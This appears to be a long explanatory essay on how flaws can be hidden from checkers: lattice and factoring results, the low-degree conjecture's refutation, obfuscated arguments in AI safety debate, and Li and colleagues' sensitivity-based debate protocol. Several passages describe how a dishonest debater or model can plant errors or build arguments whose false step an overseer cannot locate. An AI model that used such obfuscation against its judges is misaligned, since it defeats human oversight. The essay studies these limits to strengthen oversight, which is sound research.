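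*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted that version in July. In Mao's construction, each vertex has a secret string of bits, and a random table of bits determines from any two strings whether their vertices are linked. Mao chooses the strings so that no small group of them cancels out when added bit by bit without carrying. As a result, any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) links behaves exactly like independent coin tosses, where r can be any fixed whole number from 3 upwards. Each term of a low-degree polynomial involves only a few links, so the polynomial has exactly the same average under both distributions.

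A checker can nevertheless recognise these graphs by looking at many links together:

1. It picks a small multiple of log n vertices as reference points, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the others, it writes down a row of zeros and ones that records which reference points the vertex is linked to.
3. It lengthens each row by adding the products of small groups of its entries.
4. It uses Gaussian elimination to find out whether some of the lengthened rows cancel out when added together.

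The tested rows are almost certainly independent in an ordinary random graph, but some must be dependent in a planted graph, because every row comes from the same few hidden variables, which allow fewer than √n independent rows. The test takes about n² steps, roughly the time needed to read the graph.

It also works with a small amount of noise, because each row depends on so few links. If noise redraws one link in a hundred and there are 50 reference points, about 60 percent of the rows are unchanged. In a large enough graph, those rows are enough to reveal the pattern.

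Planted clique is unaffected, because the test relies on a hidden algebraic structure in Mao's graphs that a clique lacks. With a clique of 200 in a graph of a million vertices, the test would examine about 1,000 vertices, usually including none from the clique. The proofs that particular families of algorithms fail on planted clique still hold, and so do the reductions from it to other problems.

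Researchers can no longer conclude from the low-degree calculation alone that a new problem is hard for every efficient algorithm. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem. The refutation also has a gap that matters for planted errors. Mao's program for generating the graphs needs some information worked out in advance, and researchers do not know whether an ordinary efficient program can generate such an example without it.

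### Growth rates and actual costs

Asymptotic hardness is how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the instance. Concrete hardness is the number of steps the best known method takes on a particular instance. Only concrete hardness matters for a checker with a limited budget, and two results from autumn 2026 show how much it can differ from asymptotic hardness.

The exponential time hypothesis, the claim about logical formulas refuted in October, was an asymptotic assumption. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, and that the result has a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than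 try every possible assignment. Even the better version needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so although the hypothesis is false, OpenAI's algorithm doesn't make it easier to solve any formula that someone could write down.

Factoring became easier in practice, although the asymptotic assumption stayed the same. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits using the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude on 19 September. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Privacy International (2026), in *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, notes that these records did not undermine RSA's mathematical foundations.

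The number field sieve is the best published method for factoring numbers of this kind. By the usual rough formula for its running time, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit one. Weis concluded that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. If someone had hidden a flaw behind an 896-bit product of two primes in August, that number would have been larger than the public factoring record, but by late September the record had reached that size.

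### Learning with errors

Learning with errors, or LWE, is the problem of finding n secret whole numbers from many approximate equations. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on this problem being hard, as do some theorems about backdoors in trained models. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number q, the modulus. With a modulus of 101 and three secrets, one equation might be 12x + 55y + 90z ≈ 47, where the right-hand side could be off by up to 2 in either direction. Gaussian elimination would find the secrets if the equations were exact, but each cancellation adds the errors together until they are too large for the method to work.

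In another version of LWE, the checker only has to decide whether the right-hand sides come from hidden secrets or are random numbers, which means telling a planted distribution from a null one. The assumption that this is hard has unusually strong support. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for typical instances of LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for even the worst instances of certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and these problems involve estimating the lengths of the shortest steps between its points. Typical instances of LWE are therefore hard if the worst instances of these lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, although the lattice problems are probably not NP-hard.

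The most widely used systems save space by using structured versions of LWE. In Ring-LWE, a single list of random coefficients produces n equations, because rotating the list and changing some signs gives the next equation. Module-LWE combines several such blocks, and the number of blocks is its rank, k. Module-LWE underlies ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging encryption keys that most web browsers support. ML-KEM's smallest public key takes 800 bytes, while FrodoKEM, a similar system that uses plain LWE, needs 9,616 bytes for comparable security.

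On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a collection of results on lattices. The most prominent is a quantum attack on structured lattices. It solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, and for a fixed rank it takes n^(O(log n)) steps, which is quasi-polynomial. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day Anthropic released the results.

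Plain LWE is not affected. Anthropic reported no improved quantum attack on the main unstructured lattice systems, and no improved attack by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, structured or unstructured. According to CIRG, other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

The attack also doesn't threaten ML-KEM at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even at the smallest standard sizes. That is far more than the 256^8, or 2^64, steps that the formula n^(O(log n)) would give for ML-KEM's n = 256 if the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2. The attack's advantage also appears as n grows, while ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and raises k to increase security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that Anthropic's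 paper describes the attack as impractical for the standard sizes. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether the improvements will make the standard systems easier to break.

Other 2026 results weaken LWE in theory without changing its practical standing. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for plain LWE that takes about 2^(c·n/ln ln n) steps for some constant c, provided the errors are very small or the modulus is very large. The saving comes from dividing the exponent by ln ln n, which is only 1.9 when n is 1,000 and 2.6 when n is a million. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction, applies the October algorithms for logical formulas to structured LWE, but it also helps only at astronomical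 sizes.

A polynomial-time quantum algorithm for general lattice problems would be far more serious. Yilei Chen announced one in April 2024 but withdrew the claim the same month because of a bug (Aaronson 2024, *That IACR preprint*).

### Official advice and unconfirmed rumours

After Anthropic's announcement, US officials told organisations to move faster towards quantum-resistant encryption, even though ML-KEM is part of it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the change immediately. Otto (2026) adds in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency wants systems designed so operators can replace one algorithm with another. NIST (2026), the US standards body responsible for ML-KEM, issued its own statement the next day.

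CIRG likewise recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack needs. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also wants standards bodies to approve a wider range of designs, even if that means some loss of efficiency.

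Before the announcement, rumours circulated that AI companies had broken encryption in everyday use. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had no specific information about such a break and could neither dismiss the rumours nor trace their source. On 1 December, Privacy International called the rumours about RSA unfounded. The next day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The published results, such as the factoring records, would fit that description, so the statement does not confirm the rumours of a hidden breakthrough.

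### What stronger AI changes for authors and checkers

Stronger AI helps checkers find patterns that people have missed. Mao developed the final version of the rank test over several discussions with GPT 5.6, then used GPT 6 to make it faster. In July 2026 an Anthropic model and a human researcher found an overlooked symmetry in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering. CyberScoop reported that the discovery halved the scheme's effective key strength. HAWK, the structured versions of LWE and Mao's graphs all have extra algebraic structure that a checker can exploit. Plain LWE and planted clique have less of it, and neither has been broken so far.

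An object can also be detected even when the assumption behind it is sound. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. None of the failures came from solving the underlying hard problem. In some cases, a step in the construction exposed a relation that it was supposed to hide. A model that plants an error faces the same risk, because it has to choose a hard problem and also get every detail of the disguise right.

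Authors can respond by using larger instances. By the same rough formula as before, someone relying on an 896-bit number could offset a thousandfold increase in the checker's computing power by moving to about 1,170 bits. That lengthens the number from 270 digits to about 350. Nobody would notice the change in an encryption key, but a number of either length would look absurd in a market forecast. The trillion-vertex graph in the earlier planted clique example would take about 60 billion terabytes to write down. Avoiding algebraic structure also tends to make objects larger, as with FrodoKEM's keys, which are larger than ML-KEM's. A checker who can't find the flaw in a large, unexplained object can still ask why the argument needs it.

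The author also has to choose the size in advance, while a checker can return to a stored argument years later with better methods. Later checking helps only if the decision can wait or be reversed. To judge how long a flaw might stay hidden, checkers need to know which problems the strongest AI systems have tried and failed to solve. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish this information, including how much effort they spent on each system.

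## Arguments with a false step that nobody can locate

A debater who makes an obfuscated argument may know that its conclusion is false without knowing where the flaw is, whereas someone who plants a clique in a graph knows its location. The argument has far too many steps to check, only a few of them are wrong, and neither side of the debate can say which ones to look at. Irving and others had already raised this possibility in theory before 2020, when Barnes and Christiano observed that people could produce such arguments in ordinary language, in debates about physics puzzles.

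### A false proof that 8,051 is prime

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with the factoring challenge RSA-2048, but a smaller number is easier to follow. Suppose two people are debating whether 8,051 is prime, and neither knows that it equals 83 × 97. The honest debater can use a theorem of Fermat's to show that it is composite, meaning not prime. Dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p always leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 leaves 2,274. The calculation takes 12 squarings and eight doublings, and the result does not indicate what the factors are.

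The dishonest debater argues that 8,051 is prime because it has no factors other than 1 and itself. A composite number always has a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which is about 89.7 here, so the debater only has to rule out the numbers from 2 to 89. They split these into eight intervals of 11 numbers and claim, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Seven of these claims are true, but the one about 79 to 89 is false because 83 is a factor.

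An opponent could check all 88 numbers. For RSA-2048 the range runs up to about 10^308, which is too many to check. The opponent knows from Fermat's theorem that at least one of the claims is false, but not which one. If they could always identify the false interval, they could split it in half, identify the false half, and repeat until one number was left. Starting from the full range, this would find 83 in at most seven steps and a factor of RSA-2048 in at most 1,024. Anyone who could reliably locate the false claim could therefore factor large numbers quickly, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on ordinary computers.

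*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, describes a version in which the intervals extend up to the number itself. However many intervals there are, at most two of the claims are then false, one for each prime factor.

The honest debater can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of Fermat's theorem, and a judge who can't follow either argument can't tell which debater is right. A judge who understands the theorem can see independently that the conclusion is false, without finding the bad interval. Obfuscated arguments are a problem when the judge has no such independent check.

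### Why the author needs no key

The dishonest debater could write the false argument without knowing the factors. They only had to choose where the intervals begin and end, so they know no more than their opponent about which claim is false. They also didn't have to create a hard problem together with its solution, because RSA-2048 already existed. Premise 2, that a model can produce flawed cases with little effort, is therefore easier to satisfy for obfuscated arguments than for planted structures.

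Such arguments don't require factoring either. Barnes and Christiano give an example in formal logic where a false claim rests on a tree of statements. Exactly one statement at the bottom is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every extra level doubles the number of statements, so 20 levels give about a million. The example works only if neither debater can tell whether the auxiliary statements are true, which the difficulty of factoring guarantees in the RSA case.

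### What this costs a debate

Debate was meant to let people check very long arguments by following a single path through them. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each needs another 1,000 before a person can judge it, making a million steps in full. If the opponent can name the bad step, the debater who made the argument only has to expand that one, and the debate covers 2,000 steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an opponent who cannot name the bad step has to go through all million. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe this as an imbalance of effort, in which a dishonest strategy that takes little computation forces the honest side to solve an intractable problem. They propose rules that remove the imbalance for sufficiently stable arguments.

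The loss is large in theory. Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge could use debate to get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For some of these problems, a full written argument might be exponentially long. But the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. This shrinks the range of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which one party writes a polynomial-length proof and a checker who may toss coins verifies it.

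### The debates about physics

The experiments grew out of a project at OpenAI in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the project's aim as finding ways for people to get correct and helpful answers from experts in fields they don't know. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that people who knew more physics debated in front of judges who knew little. The participants included other researchers and paid contractors.

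The team recruited its judges online, and the first ones did badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. Barnes and Christiano then introduced a screening test. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate puzzles would still be hard for them.

One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. Others were about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each debate, one person defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Rule changes countered several dishonest tactics, such as using "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice plus its air bubble in another. Barnes and Christiano found no rule change that countered obfuscated arguments.

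Each argument was a tree in which a debater supported an answer with a few subquestions and answers, then supported each of those in the same way. The tree contained a flaw if one of its answers was obviously worse than the honest debater's, or if some answers failed to support the one above them. Barnes and Christiano published a dishonest tree for each of the three puzzles and saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of them without examining every node. Even at the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. One reader noticed that in the ball puzzle, the honest debater had spread their doubts over the parts just as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

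Honest arguments were almost as hard for the judge to assess. Barnes and Christiano drew up parts of two honest trees, and each had about 30 nodes with less than half of it filled in. At the ends of the branches, where the judge has to decide, the largest disagreement was over a statement that one side considered about 100 percent likely to be true and the other 96 percent. If an argument needs 30 independent statements and each is 96 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29 percent. The effect of one false statement depends on the argument's sensitivity, which is Li and colleagues' measure of how easily a few wrong subclaims overturn a conclusion.

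A judge can't easily settle a disagreement over whether a statement is 96 or 100 percent likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano scored debaters on how much probability they had given to what turned out to be true. If the honest debater says 99.9 percent and the opponent says 96, a logarithmic scoring rule favours the honest debater only if the judge is more than about 98.9 percent sure of the statement. Barnes and Christiano wrote that a judge would usually need to be at least 99 percent sure, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. In an honest argument tree for the iceberg puzzle, it took more than 20 nodes to reach the end of just one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost at one node because they had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it.

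### What the debates did not measure

The published account contains no figures for how often obfuscated arguments won and no comparison of how judges ruled on obfuscated and honest trees. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. In the interview with Filan, she said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can produce such arguments at will. They had written some, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could do it in general. The effect was even less clear in debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater can also win those by being vague or changing the subject.

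The experiments may understate or overstate the problem. Barnes suggested that AI models might be better at this kind of argument than people, in which case the experiments understate it. She has since said that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence. The experiments are good evidence that skilled people sometimes cannot refute a false argument in front of a lay judge, but weak evidence of how often this would happen.

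### Do false arguments look different?

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA argument to defeat a real debate, because the argument looks nothing like an honest proof. It asks the judge to accept a long list of claims that nobody could be expected to check, while the correctness proof for a primality test is short. One reader asked why the judge could not verify the whole honest proof. Barnes largely agreed for this example, telling Filan that a mistake in the proof would obviously be far easier to find than the factors. A judge could learn to reject arguments that rest on hard computational problems.

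That remedy would not have worked for the physics puzzles, because the honest trees, like the dishonest ones, were long and complicated, and an error in one place could bring down the whole argument. An expert might still feel that something was off. Barnes said that in mechanics she might be suspicious of a debater who analysed all the forces where an argument about energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which strategies were reasonable. Most judges are in that position in most fields, and the dishonest side only needs the judge to see nothing wrong. An expert's suspicion is also hard to pass on, because it comes from having solved many problems and not from an argument that a judge could check.

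Comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* give another reason to doubt that factoring is typical. One commenter points out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, which is easy in factoring but may not be in other subjects. The reply adds that a search for factors yields nothing until it succeeds. In tasks such as finding the best product or plan, further work usually turns up a somewhat better answer, which an opponent with more time can use to discredit the first one.

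### When a debater could have found the flaw

Barnes later distinguished two kinds of argument, which explains why the RSA argument and the primality proof differ even though their authors can defend them in the same words. Some arguments break a claim into parts that match the debaters' own concepts, so the debaters could quickly tell which part was wrong if one were. For example, a mathematician who understands the ideas behind a primality test can tell fairly quickly whether a proposed lemma is right. Other arguments break a claim into parts that the debaters have no way of judging. The RSA argument is of this kind, because no concept helps anyone tell whether a given interval contains a factor of RSA-2048.

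When an expert finds no mistake in an argument, the judge needs to know how likely the expert was to find one, which is a separate question from whether the argument is correct. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the argument is as likely to be sound as flawed. If the expert would catch an existing flaw 99 times out of 100, finding nothing raises the probability that the argument is sound to 99 percent. If the expert had only a one-in-a-million chance of catching the flaw, the probability hardly moves from 50 percent. Barnes and Christiano noted that an honest debater might be able to find any flaw and still have no way to convince the judge of that.

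Even the primality proof is short only for someone who has the right concepts. The usual proof of Fermat's theorem uses the product of all the numbers from 1 to p−1, which takes one line to write in algebra. For a number the size of RSA-2048, a judge who wanted to see every multiplication would have to go through more than 10^616 of them, compared with about 10^308 trial divisions in the dishonest argument.

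Jalali and Ježil (2025), in *Feasibility of Primality in Bounded Arithmetic*, study how much reasoning is needed to prove the AKS primality test correct. In 2002, AKS became the first primality test that always gives the right answer in polynomial time without random choices. Jalali and Ježil explain that if polynomial-time reasoning were enough to prove that every number the test rejects is composite, the proof would yield a fast factoring algorithm. Unless factoring is easy, a valid proof must therefore show that the factors exist without giving a fast way to find them. Their proof uses a stronger theory that can also count the members of very large sets. Needing such a theory may be unusual. Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Reductions in TFNP*, know of no other fast algorithm in the literature whose correctness proof appears to need more than polynomial-time reasoning,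 though they construct some artificial ones.

### Searching for an error that must exist

A checker who knows that a conclusion is false also knows that the argument for it contains an error. Complexity theorists call the task of finding that error a total search problem, one in which a solution always exists and anyone can quickly check a proposed one. Finding a solution may still be hard, as it may be when factoring a composite number. Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2017), in *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions*, cite Megiddo's result that no total search problem can be NP-complete unless every contradictory logical formula has a short proof that it is contradictory. Most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist, so evidence that errors are hard to locate has to come from problems like factoring rather than from NP-completeness.

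Goldberg and Papadimitriou define a problem called Wrong Proof, which is very close to the situation in a debate. The proof has 2^n lines, or about 10^30 when n = 100, too many for anyone to write down. A small circuit, meaning a fixed network of logical operations, takes any line number and returns that line and the numbers of the earlier lines it supposedly follows from. Two of the lines contradict each other. Since the rules of the system never lead to a contradiction, at least one line does not follow from the lines the circuit gives for it, and the task is to find such a line. An AI debater that could state and justify any step on request, but could never write out the whole argument, would play the same role as the circuit.

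Factoring problems can be translated into Wrong Proof, so a fast method for Wrong Proof could also be used to factor numbers. Wrong Proof is hard because of the proof's length. Fleming and colleagues point out that the error is easy to find once someone has written the proof out in full.

*Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) studies the same search in resolution, a simple proof system that captures the core reasoning of modern programs for solving logical formulas. Suppose somebody presents a resolution proof that a formula is contradictory, but the checker knows variable values that make the formula true. The proof's last line is false. If it follows correctly from earlier lines, at least one of those must be false for the known values, and the checker can work out which. By tracing the falsehood back, the checker must eventually reach a step that doesn't follow. If the proof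 is a tree with 20 levels, this takes at most 20 moves, even with a million statements at the bottom.

The checker's known values correspond to the concepts in Barnes's distinction, because they settle whether any given part of the argument is true, but they are not always enough to find the error. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* proves that finding the invalid step is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a class of search problems that always have a solution and can be solved by making local improvements until none remain. The checker can always work out the next step of the search, but the search can take exponentially many steps. A checker can therefore fail to locate an error because nobody can tell which branch is false, as with RSA-2048, or because reaching the error takes too many steps.

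Typical cases can be hard too. Goldberg and Papadimitriou cite a theorem by Hubáček, Naor and Yogev that hard-on-average problems in NP yield total search problems that are also hard on average. The theorem doesn't require anyone to generate hard instances together with their solutions. Even in Impagliazzo's Pessiland, where nobody could plant a flaw that only they could locate, there might still be errors that everyone knows exist but nobody can find. Hiding an error's location seems to require a weaker assumption than hiding its existence.

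### Finding one false claim about a clique

Any contradictory list of conditions also produces a total search problem. Every assignment of values to the variables violates at least one condition, and the task is to find one. *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* (2022) describes the converse for algorithms that query their input a few bits at a time. For these algorithms, every total search problem is equivalent to finding a violated condition in some contradictory list. *How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP* (2024) connects this with the search for a bad line in a proof. If textbook propositional logic can prove a list contradictory in quasi-polynomial length, a method for finding the bad line in a supposed proof of a contradiction will also find a violated condition in that list.

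In *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity* (2026), de Rezende, Engström and colleagues proved a limit on cutting planes, a proof system that reasons with linear inequalities. They showed, without relying on any unproved assumption, that for typical dense random graphs with no clique of a given size, the system needs exponentially long proofs that no such clique exists. An honest author who used that system would also have to present an argument too long to read.

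The researchers then studied how hard it is to refute one specific false claim, that a named group of vertices forms a clique. Two people each receive half of the binary digits of every vertex's number, and together they must find two vertices in the group that are not linked. The researchers proved that the amount the two people must communicate grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of vertices, even if they may make random choices and sometimes fail.

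The bound applies only when missing links are rare. In a random graph where half of all pairs are unlinked, the two people can pick two members at random, share their digits, and expect to find a missing link in about two tries. The theorem also limits communication, not computing time. A single checker with all the digits could test every pair in the group. For 1,000 vertices, that is about 500,000 pairs, which a computer could test in a fraction of a second. The result applies to checkers who divide the evidence, such as two reviewers who each see half of the facts behind every claim, and pooling the evidence removes the difficulty.

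## How the form of an argument fixes the cost of checking it

An obfuscated argument can hide its flaw because one false step among thousands of true ones is enough to invalidate the conclusion. If the conclusion would still hold despite a few false steps, an author defending a falsehood would have to get many steps wrong, and a checker who picked steps at random would soon find one. Li and colleagues made this idea precise in October 2026 by proving that one number, which a checker can calculate from an argument's structure, determines roughly how many statements they must examine to find out whether the conclusion is true.

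The result applies to decompositions with q subclaims at each of d levels. The author labels each subclaim true or false, and both sides agree beforehand on a rule for combining the labels, such as requiring all or most of them to be true.

### Where a flaw can hide

Suppose an author argues that a drug works because its main trial was reliable and at least two of three laboratories reproduced the effect. This argument has four subclaims, one about the trial and one about each laboratory, and the author answers "true" to all of them.

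A sensitive block is a set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if exactly those answers were wrong. In this example, the answer about the trial is a sensitive block on its own, and so are the answers about any two laboratories. The answer about a single laboratory is not, because the other two laboratories would still support the claim. In symbols, if f is the rule, x is the list of answers, and x^B is the same list with the answers in B reversed, then B is sensitive when f(x^B) ≠ f(x).

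If the conclusion is false, the wrong answers must form a sensitive block. An author who could choose the block would do best to choose at random, so that the checker can't guess it. Suppose the author picks the trial 40 percent of the time and each pair of laboratories 20 percent of the time. Each of the four answers is then wrong 40 percent of the time, so a checker who examines one subclaim has a 40 percent chance of finding a falsehood, whichever one they choose. The author can't reduce that chance, because a checker who examines the trial 40 percent of the time and each laboratory 20 percent of the time has at least a 40 percent chance of hitting any sensitive block.

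Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, is 1 divided by that probability, which gives 2.5 here. It is the solution to two optimisation problems, one for each side:

- **The author's problem.** Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B ≥ 0, so that for every subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest possible total, max Σ_B w_B.
- **The checker's problem.** Give each subclaim i a weight t_i ≥ 0, so that the weights inside every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total, min Σ_i t_i.

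In the drug example, the author gives a weight of 1 to the trial and ½ to each pair of laboratories, while the checker gives 1 to the trial and ½ to each laboratory. Both totals are 2.5, and dividing the weights by 2.5 gives the percentages above. Both problems are linear programs, which optimise a sum subject to linear limits, and each is the dual of the other. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first as packing blocks and the second as hitting them, and notes that duality makes their optimal totals equal. The totals can differ if the weights must be whole numbers. In the example, at most two blocks fit without overlapping, but hitting every block takes three subclaims.

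Complexity theorists developed these ideas to count how much of an input a verifier has to read. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Aaronson studied a verifier that may toss coins. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines this verifier as one that must always accept the input it expects and must reject at least half the time when the function has a different value. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* points out that it must therefore look inside every sensitive block at least half the time. Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to debates, with the author's answers as the input.

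### Conjunctions and majorities

If all q subclaims must hold, each one is a sensitive block by itself. The author needs only one false subclaim and can put it anywhere, so the checker can do no better than pick a subclaim at random, which gives ρ = q.

Suppose a conclusion requires a majority of 99 subclaims to hold, as in the earlier example of papers in a field, and the author says 66 of them do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong, so a checker who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a falsehood. That makes ρ about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the number of subclaims grows. The choice of weights matters, because picking from all 99 subclaims would guarantee only a 17 in 99 chance.

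The difference grows with each level. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, an argument three levels deep has 99³ = 970,299 statements at the bottom. The table compares four arguments of this size, each using a single form at every level.

| Rule and claimed answers | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims must hold | 99 | 970,299 |
| A majority must hold, and the author claims 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
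| A majority must hold, and the author claims 66 | about 4 | about 64 |
| A majority must hold, and the author claims all 99 | about 2 | about 8 |

The last column shows how many runs of the debate described below are needed to catch a lie, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In the first row, one false statement at the bottom can make the main claim false. In the third row, the main claim is false only if at least 17 top-level subclaims are false, at least 17 under each of those are false, and so on, which makes at least 4,913 false statements at the bottom.

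ρ depends on the claimed answers as well as the rule. In the earlier debate over whether 8,051 is prime, someone who says the number is composite can point to an interval that contains a factor, and the checker only has to look there, so ρ = 1. Someone who says it is prime has to be right about all eight intervals, so ρ = 8.

### A debate that uses the checker's weights

Li and colleagues turned the checker's weights into rules for a debate between an author and an opponent. Before the debate begins, the organisers set a limit on ρ.

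1. The author answers the main question.
2. The author splits the claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the agreed rule does not lead from these answers to the author's answer, the author loses.
3. The opponent calculates ρ for the subclaims. If it exceeds the limit, the author loses.
4. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the checker's weights, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
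5. After d levels, a human judge answers the question that remains. The author wins if the judge agrees with them.

If the author's main answer is wrong, the author loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is the limit on the total weight at each level and d is the number of levels. When an answer at some level is wrong, at least one answer about its subclaims must also be wrong, or the rule would have led to the right answer. Correcting all the wrong answers would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so the opponent picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at the next level, and the probabilities multiply over d levels.

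With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 300 runs have a 99 percent chance of catching it at least once. Each run needs one human judgment, so 300 judgments replace 970,299. If every subclaim must hold, the debate takes no less work than reading the whole argument.

The opponent needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which one is false. The guarantee therefore covers both an author who knows where the falsehood is and one who has made an obfuscated argument and doesn't know where it is. It also holds for every individual claim, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, an earlier method for the same kind of argument, holds only on average.

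An honest author always wins if they can find a decomposition within the limit and answer every subclaim correctly. The opponent also has to solve the linear program. For a majority vote, the weights follow from symmetry, but for an irregular rule, the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with q. In practice, such rules would need few subclaims.

A limit on ρ also limits the length of the argument. If the checker can handle a ρ^d of at most 1,000, ρ can be as high as 10 with three levels but only about 3.2 with six. A limit of 3.2 would rule out even a claim that two thirds of many studies agree.

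### Why no other way of checking does much better

Li and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a cleverer checker cannot find a single false subclaim in a large conjunction any faster. They gave the checker the complete tree of subclaims, an honest opponent to help it, unlimited conversation with the author and unlimited computing power. They counted only m, the number of questions the checker and its helper put to the human judge.

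Suppose an argument's conclusion is true and ρ is at least some fixed value at every step. The theorem guarantees that, for any such checker, a different set of answers from the judge would make the conclusion false, yet the checker could distinguish the two sets with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, for ε below ½, the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments. For the three-level conjunction of 99 subclaims, 99 percent reliability requires about 951,000 judgments. With only 1,000, the checker's two error rates add up to at least 0.999, compared with 1 for guessing.

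The proof uses the author's side of the linear program:

1. Run the checker on the true argument and note how likely it is to ask about each bottom statement. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Choose a sensitive block at random with the author's weights, first among the top-level subclaims, then among the subclaims under each chosen one, and so on down to the bottom.
3. At each level, any given subclaim is chosen with a probability of at most 1/ρ, so any given bottom statement ends up in the block with a probability of at most 1/ρ^d.
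4. Reverse the judge's answers in that block. The conclusion is now false, but the checker asks about a reversed answer with a probability of at most m/ρ^d. Otherwise it sees exactly what it saw before and gives the same verdict.

The random choice in step 2 doesn't depend on the checker, so the same way of spreading the falsehoods works against every checker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan implied a bound of this order, but they add the visible tree and give an explicit limit on the checker's advantage.

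### Hiding without a hard problem

The bound in this theorem holds because the checker has not asked about the statements that are false, and no amount of computing can supply the missing answers. It therefore doesn't depend on factoring, finding planted cliques or any other problem being hard. A checker that fails to find a planted clique has the whole graph but lacks the computing power to search it. This bound would still hold in Impagliazzo's Algorithmica, where P equals NP. The author needs no key to hide a falsehood, and the bound is the same when the falsehood is an honest mistake.

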